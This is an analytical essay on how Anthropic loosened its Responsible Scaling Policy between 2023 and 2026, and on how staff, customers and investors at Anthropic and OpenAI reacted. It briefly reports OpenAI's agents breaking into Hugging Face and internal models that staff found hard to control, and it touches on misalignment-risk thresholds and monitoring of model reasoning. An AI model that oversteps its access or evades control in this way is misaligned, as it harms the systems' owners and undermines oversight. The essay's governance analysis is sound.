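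### The promise to define the next level first

When Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, it had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would require. It compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The timing matters because a company that writes the rules for a model it already wants to sell has a reason to make them easy to meet.

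In version 2.1 of its scaling policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It acknowledged this in the changelog, explaining that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. On its policy page, Anthropic announced the new approach but did not mention the promise it had dropped.

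Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, 52 days later, on May 22, 2025. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that ASL-4 remained undefined. A spokesperson told him the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

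Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, specifies the abilities that would probably call for ASL-4, but for the safeguards it includes only a plan to add more information "in a future update". In 2023 the company had committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Lovely also notes that Anthropic had promised detailed tests for early warning signs, which the new version lacked.

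Strictly speaking, Anthropic loosened this commitment rather than missing it, because it removed the commitment first. It also said it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution and hadn't determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic never went on to fulfill the commitment. In version 3.0, it stopped using ASLs to set requirements for future models, calling fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it's hard to write safeguards for abilities nobody has seen, which is why it chose to define only one level ahead.

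### A footnote about insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. The substantive change was to a footnote on who the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

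This change was larger than it sounds because the standard no longer covered employees who could easily reach the model weights. Anthropic defines these sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered basic insiders, who have no standing access and can't request temporary access.

Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft of the model's weights. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. But even if such a theft is unlikely, as Anthropic could reply, a single employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model.

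The timing matters because a demanding reading of the insider rule could have meant that the safeguards weren't ready just before a major launch. In that case, the policy allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If none were good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights. It also couldn't train an equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

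Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic and later led its rewriting, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people at the company had thought ASL-3 meant preventing even technical staff with authorized access to the weights from stealing them. He considers this "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Others had understood the standard less strictly all along. His account suggests that Anthropic chose the reading it could meet by launch. Anthropic was adding new protections that same month, so this doesn't mean the weights became easier to steal.

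### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, in the same week as the company's dispute with the Pentagon. It no longer contains the "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Instead, it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

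In the table, SL4 is the fourth of five levels on a security scale from the research institute RAND. It roughly means protecting model weights from states.

| A model that can... | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 protections | Strong argument that small groups won't become much more dangerous |
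| Help expert teams make new weapons | ASL-4 expected, but undefined | ASL-3-strength protections for more types of use | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with SL4 |
| Do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a case that misalignment risks are acceptable | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security; a similar case expected | Security research, internal monitoring, alignment tests and public reports | Strong argument covering states, insiders and the AI itself, probably with SL4 |

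Anthropic dropped its promise of stronger future safeguards without lowering any it already had. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. The old policy started with strict future requirements that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker requirements that Anthropic raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold just as it was becoming relevant. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". Anthropic did voluntarily publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. After February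 24, however, it had to describe such risks but no longer had to show that they were acceptable.

Version 3.0 also leaves out an earlier promise to prepare procedures for pausing training and to run exercises on them.

### What version 3.0 added

The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal ones that pose significant additional risk, whereas a system card is mostly about one model. The company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable, must approve the report.

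Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress. By April 2, just over five weeks after publication, it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on data retention. Meeting these two quickly is weak evidence that it will meet the harder ones. Anthropic replaced the security research goal with more detailed targets.

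Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to motivate staff better than the old policy did. He compares it to running a 5K, where trying for a personal best makes him faster than trying for a world record. But he says it is "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old threat to stop development.

The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and is also redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. No model met the first condition when the policy took effect. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer would see very sensitive information and that Anthropic had almost no experience with the process. Many possible reviewers also have social ties to its staff, or might hope for donations from them. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower,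 and says the company was already arranging a review of its first report.

The policy still contains promises to delay development, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If even one serious competitor is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic has therefore committed to delay only when competition puts the least pressure on it to continue. Karnofsky himself rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of this part of the policy as "pretty low".

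Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at comparable cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It gave staff a way to report violations to someone other than the officer who runs the policy.

### The revisions of April to July 2026

After readers asked whether version 3.0 allowed Anthropic to pause when no commitment required it, version 3.1 clarified that it did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. This doesn't restore the old pledge, because Anthropic could strongly consider pausing and still decide not to.

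Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This is the clearest tightening of the policy since February, because someone other than management can start a review below the high threshold.

In version 3.3 of its scaling policy, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The weapon no longer has to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, only comparable or worse damage, which makes the policy stricter on that point. But the model now has to replace expertise that only a few hundred specialists have. Previously, it only had to help a capable team significantly, so a model could have met the old threshold without meeting the new one.

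Anthropic has repeatedly revised the AI research threshold, which defines a "highly capable" model. Compulsory outside review and both promises to delay therefore depend on it. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of yearly gains of 4.2 times in computing power, 2.8 times in algorithms and 3 times in the use of finished models. Two years of progress in one would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly a thousand.

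By version 3.4, the pace had to be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. If that record were 50-fold a year, the threshold would rise to 2,500-fold, because doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Models can now also cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If AI greatly sped up research but other things slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant, Anthropic would not count that as crossing under the test of pace. Its reason is that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, but AI could therefore be doing much of the research without triggering the rule.

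Version 3.4 also guarantees an unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. Others get a minimally redacted copy. In exchange, Anthropic must publicly disclose when it has redacted something, which it says it was already doing.

### The case against stopping alone

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, it said the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.

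Anthropic changed the policy partly because it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. US politics had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible".

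Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the expected security requirements by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He thinks some rivals would welcome such a pause as an opportunity, and politicians would dismiss the company as alarmist. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

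The strength of this argument depends on the type of risk. For help with weapons, it is as strong as the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause about rivals. The danger of a company losing control of its own model is different, because each developer adds to it. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 5.9%, and it falls to 4.0% if one developer pauses. But if the other two relied on that developer's safety research, and their risk rises to 3% each without it, the total stays at 5.9%.

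With these invented numbers, Anthropic's argument holds only if its presence at the frontier makes rivals about a third safer for this type of risk. Anthropic says it would lose the ability to do safety research if it stopped, but neither the company nor Karnofsky estimates how much that research reduces anyone else's risk.

Karnofsky's better argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. It's a serious problem when the company that would suffer from a test result also interprets it. Possible solutions include removing the consequence or having outsiders interpret the result, but Anthropic made outside interpretation compulsory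 only in rare cases.

### A safeguard against market pressure

The difficulty for Anthropic is that its pause commitment would have mattered precisely because rivals were racing ahead. A company with no competitors can slow down without promising to. As Anthropic presented it to the British government, the 2023 pledge was valuable because the company would stop when its safeguards fell behind, whatever the commercial cost.

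Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. In 2023 he had worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR suggested in its original proposal an exception for when others rushed forward. Anthropic's policy had a similar footnote from October 2024. He's right that the written commitment was conditional, but Anthropic never invoked the exception. It removed the pledge in advance of a situation that, by its own account, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies and left staff with two incompatible plans to follow in the meantime.

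Anthropic's claim that circumstances had changed is weaker than its announcement suggests. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, people were much more forgiving of a broken promise when the president cited new information. Anthropic cited the political climate, but Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update" and that the rewrite was mainly about correcting design flaws. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 after that, and both still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy.

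Karnofsky acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

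## Did staff leave or protest?

Employees often learn of a broken commitment before outsiders do, and some took the job partly because of that commitment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, said in a 2024 interview that the compute pledge had been key to recruiting people and that OpenAI broke it. Breaking a promise that attracted staff could also drive them away, and OpenAI did lose a large share of its safety researchers in 2024. Anthropic weakened its commitments more explicitly in 2026, but the best-known employees who left that year gave other reasons.

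### Who left OpenAI in 2024

William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024. In April, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit the same month. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in mid-May, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research groups.

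More people left over the summer. In an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by late August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman names eight of the more recent departures, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. The estimate comes from one former employee who had left four months earlier, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety.

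Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Saunders took up public advocacy, and in August they wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill to dispute OpenAI's objections to it.

| Person | Departure in 2024 | Reason given in public | Compute or a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Resigned, February | "No comment" at the time | Neither |
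| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Fired, April | OpenAI alleged a leak | Said later that OpenAI broke the compute pledge |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned, April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Neither at first; later spoke of a betrayed plan |
| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned, May | A new project that was personally meaningful | Neither |
| Jan Leike | Resigned, May | Long disagreement with leadership about priorities | Compute, but not the pledge |
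| John Schulman | Resigned, August | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on work | Neither; denied that OpenAI lacked support for alignment research |

Of those who resigned, Leike came closest to naming the missed commitment. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". But he didn't mention the 20%, and his complaint was much broader. He also wanted more work on security, monitoring and societal impact, and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Snyder and Borghard distinguish anger at inconsistency from dislike of the policy itself. Leike mostly disliked the policy, and would probably have objected to it even if OpenAI had never promised a number.

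There is some evidence that broken promises also mattered. A person with inside knowledge told Vox that employees had gradually stopped believing OpenAI would do what it said. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to the California bill was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, companies would make voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities, which would become a template for law. His complaint was about this promise rather than the one about compute.

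### Other explanations for the exodus

The board crisis of November 2023 is the most serious confounder. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, and he was rarely seen after Altman returned. Three board members who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said this "sealed the deal" for him, although he had already been thinking about leaving. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in May 2024 that Altman had misled the board about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

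Most of the people who spoke to Kahn also said that the team's access to compute got worse after the crisis. The crisis may therefore have caused both the missed commitment and the resignations, in which case people might have left even if OpenAI had provided all the compute it had promised.

OpenAI's exit agreements make it harder to tell why employees left. The company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused stood to lose equity. Kokotajlo refused, which he expected to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. The agreements became widely known only after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and Altman then promised to fix them. In a friendly farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, but the agreements make his statement weak evidence of what he thought.

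In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other channels fail. About half signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. They were protesting secrecy and retaliation, not the missed commitment, although the letter came soon after it.

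Some people would have left anyway. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that 67% of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a steady rate, the share remaining after eight months is

0.67^(8/24) ≈ 0.875

At that rate, about four of 30 safety researchers would have left between January and August 2024. Going by Kokotajlo's figures, about 14 did. The calculation is crude, since safety researchers aren't typical employees and the 67% already includes some of the upheaval. But the difference is too large for ordinary turnover to explain.

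OpenAI also lost people on the other side of the compute dispute. Fortune (2024) reports that Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures on the same day in September 2024, and that Altman described the departures as amicable and uncoordinated. Murati and McGrew had reportedly been involved in refusing the compute, so a count of senior departures after the broken pledge would include people from both sides of the dispute.

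### Anthropic's staff and version 3.0

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9, 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. He wrote that "the world is in peril", listed AI and bioweapons among several connected crises, and said he planned to study poetry. He could have known the rewrite was coming, because Karnofsky had been arguing for it inside the company for a year. But the reasons reported from his letter concern the state of the world, not changes to the RSP.

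Several Anthropic employees defended the new policy in public. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes some of them. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said it was trying to work out which firm commitments had the most influence now that the prospects for policy and coordination were worse. He added that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad".

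After the first version of the policy came out, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them hadn't read the document. He also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. After version 3.0, he said he had claimed only that the policy showed where the lines were, without promising that they would stay there. He also accepted that the case for such policies had weakened, because it depended on governments turning them into regulation.

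Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says some Anthropic staff had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. But he doubts senior employees will say the company deceived them, because they helped write the policy and probably took part in changing it. He also notes their shares have made them very rich.

Even the dissent was mild. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, noted the ethical case for not imposing a serious existential risk on the world, which thezvi considers reasonably strong. All of this is weak evidence of what the average employee thinks, because employees who agree with a company's decision can post about it freely, while those who disagree have good reasons to keep it internal.

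### Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He says that neither company is acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

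Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined around May 2026, after the company had removed the pause commitment. His resignation was therefore not a delayed reaction to version 3.0. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he joined because of the company's reputation for safety. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

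Coxon left over the AI race. Anthropic had cited the same competition when it loosened the RSP, but Coxon did not give that change as a reason for leaving.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had long benefited from its reputation for candor about danger. State of AI finds this implausible because no bank selling the shares would want such headlines. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it vested. That was a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, which makes his concern more believable, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

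Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of what he said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, although he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

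Many employees had already voiced this kind of worry openly by then. In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures, and Nolan later put the total above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it's hard to call it a protest against either of them. Still, the signers wanted something close to what the pause commitment had offered, but for the whole industry.

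### Hiring and retention

If many employees quietly minded the broken commitments, the effect might show up in the companies' hiring and retention. SignalFire compared retention at several companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Zeki Data used public information from August 2026 to count arrivals and departures among 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

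| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly staff growth since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not published |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, Fortune (2025) reports. This is consistent with OpenAI losing engineers over its missed pledge, but SignalFire says some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". Both firms also count engineers of every kind, most of whom had no stake in the Superalignment team's budget.

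Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures is also misleading on its own, because a company that hires very fast gets a high ratio even if many people leave. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each began 2025 with 100 researchers and engineers and grew at their average rates. Anthropic would add a net 152 people, which at 22 arrivals per departure means about 159 arrivals and 7 departures. OpenAI would add a net 97, with about 118 arrivals and 21 departures. OpenAI would therefore lose three times as many people as Anthropic, a somewhat smaller gap than the one between their ratios.

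The figures are least useful for version 3.0 because SignalFire's retention data and Zeki's ratio for Anthropic both end before February 2026. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), doesn't break retention down by AI company. The earlier figures do cover 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, narrowed its security standard, and still hired 22 people for each one it lost.

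Evidence about the months after version 3.0 is fragmentary. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, more than to any other destination. One was John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and moved in June. The loosened policy may have hurt recruitment, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from hiring him.

DeepMind has the steepest decline, from about 12 arrivals per departure in 2023 to 2. Google published a model card late in that period, but current and former staff instead talked to Nolan about better offers elsewhere, low morale, and a shift from open-ended research to products. Zeki's researchers add that DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team had trouble getting the compute it needed. My guess is that staff react much more to changes in their own work than to changes in a policy document,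 though two companies are little evidence.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's head of safety systems, head of ethics and former head of mission alignment all left in the summer of 2026, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the wider reshuffle mainly to strategy, which makes it difficult to read the safety leaders' departures as a protest.

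Then OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 9 it said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no further details.

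The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

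Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox, which she had permission to use for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press. Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

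Neither account concerns a weakened commitment. Balesni was working on commitments that didn't exist yet. The letter urges OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, but the researchers feared that OpenAI would break the promise and did not allege that it already had. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. That concern is fair whichever side is right about the emails and documents, because a company that polices itself also decides who keeps their job.

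### Doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She cites more than two dozen sources, who said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

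OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

By Mills's account, these employees weren't reacting to a weakened commitment either. The old RSP is still relevant to their debate, because before February 2026 an employee who thought Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind could point to its written commitment not to train or deploy. Now that employee has to persuade management that stopping is a good idea.

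### What the departures cost

OpenAI lost expertise in 2024. Leike's team had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and Goldman notes that some of the best ways to control today's models came from people working on AGI safety. Some of that expertise went to a competitor when Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic.

It's much harder to show that the departures slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI chose to end the Superalignment project, and some of the remaining staff continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Its research and engineering staff kept growing at an average of 97% a year. Nobody has published an estimate of delayed products or lost revenue, and 14 people are too few to show up in company-wide figures.

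This penalty may also be weak, because the employees most upset by a broken safety promise are often the ones whose work the company has just decided to spend less on. If OpenAI wanted the compute for products, some managers may have seen a benefit in the resignations of people who were asking for it. A walkout by the engineers who train its main models would probably hurt the company more. In the earlier model, A therefore depends heavily on who leaves.

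OpenAI responded to the departures with two steps, neither of which restored the compute. It set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

### Who objects next time?

Resignations may make the next retreat easier, because the people most willing to object are also the most willing to leave. Kokotajlo made a version of this argument to Goldman, saying that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. As a hypothetical example, 20 of a company's 30 safety researchers would object to a broken promise. If 14 researchers leave, including 12 of those 20, then 8 of the remaining 16 would object. The share of objectors would fall from two-thirds to half.

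Some employees kept objecting after they left. Fortune reports that twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court in 2025 to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's nonprofit mission, and that several of them then signed an open letter on the same subject. New objectors also appeared. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter about slowing AI development, many times the number who worked on AGI safety there in 2024. Hubinger and Marks criticized the industry's direction under their own names while working for Anthropic.

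Signing a letter that the employer endorses, however, takes less courage than opposing a particular launch, and former employees can no longer see the compute budgets and unfinished safety tests that would inform their objections. Dismissals could do more damage than resignations because they also affect the people who stay. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". That uncertainty would make outsiders less likely to hear about the next missed commitment, since the compute shortfall became public only because people familiar with the team's work talked to a reporter.

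## Did customers or investors pull back?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public figures show no loss of customers or investors after either company weakened a commitment. But both companies have grown so fast that they could have had a fairly large loss without the figures showing it. Anthropic has published enough detail to estimate how large that loss could be.

### OpenAI's users and investors

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and Kahn reported the same month that the company had refused the team's requests for compute. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024. It counted 500 million by the end of March 2025, two weeks before it replaced its Preparedness Framework, and 800 million in October 2025.

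ChatGPT gained about 43 million users a month in the seven months before the Preparedness Framework changed and about 50 million a month in the six months after. Growth over those periods fell from 150% to 60%, which could be read as a reaction to the new framework. But percentage growth nearly always falls as a service gets bigger, and it's hard to believe that many of these users had heard of the framework.

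OpenAI's revenue also kept rising. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Investors valued the company at $80 billion or more in February 2024, $157 billion that October and $300 billion in March 2025. Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026) gives the latest valuation as $1.25 billion, almost certainly a misprint for trillion.

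Business customers did shift toward a competitor, but much later. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from corporate card company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The shift doesn't look like punishment for OpenAI's broken promises, because Anthropic had removed its own pause commitment two months earlier. Customers who object to weakened commitments have few frontier developers left to switch to.

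### What Anthropic's customers spent

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew about 1,300%, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

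Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times as much. The measure counts upgrades, cutbacks and cancellations but excludes new customers. In June, before the figure was public, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had estimated 140% to 170%.

Anthropic's retention figure for the end of September 2026 is useful here because it covers customers who were already buying in the autumn of 2025, while the pause commitment was still in force. Seven months after Anthropic removed that commitment, these customers were spending far more than before.

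Net revenue retention can still be high when many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $100,000 last year, or $1 million in total. If three leave and the other seven spend $9 million between them this year, net revenue retention is 900%, even though 30% of the customers have left.

Anthropic also earns far more from some customers than from others. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Growth in a few large accounts could therefore easily outweigh the loss of hundreds of small ones.

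### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, according to results it added to its prospectus on November 2. The first-quarter figure in this table is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure (16,286 − 11,555).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase over previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,731 million | | |
| Second | $11,555 million | $6,824 million | 144% |
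| Third | $16,956 million | $5,401 million | 47% |

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, five weeks before the end of the first quarter. Someone who believes customers punish companies for broken promises might therefore interpret the third-quarter results as that punishment.

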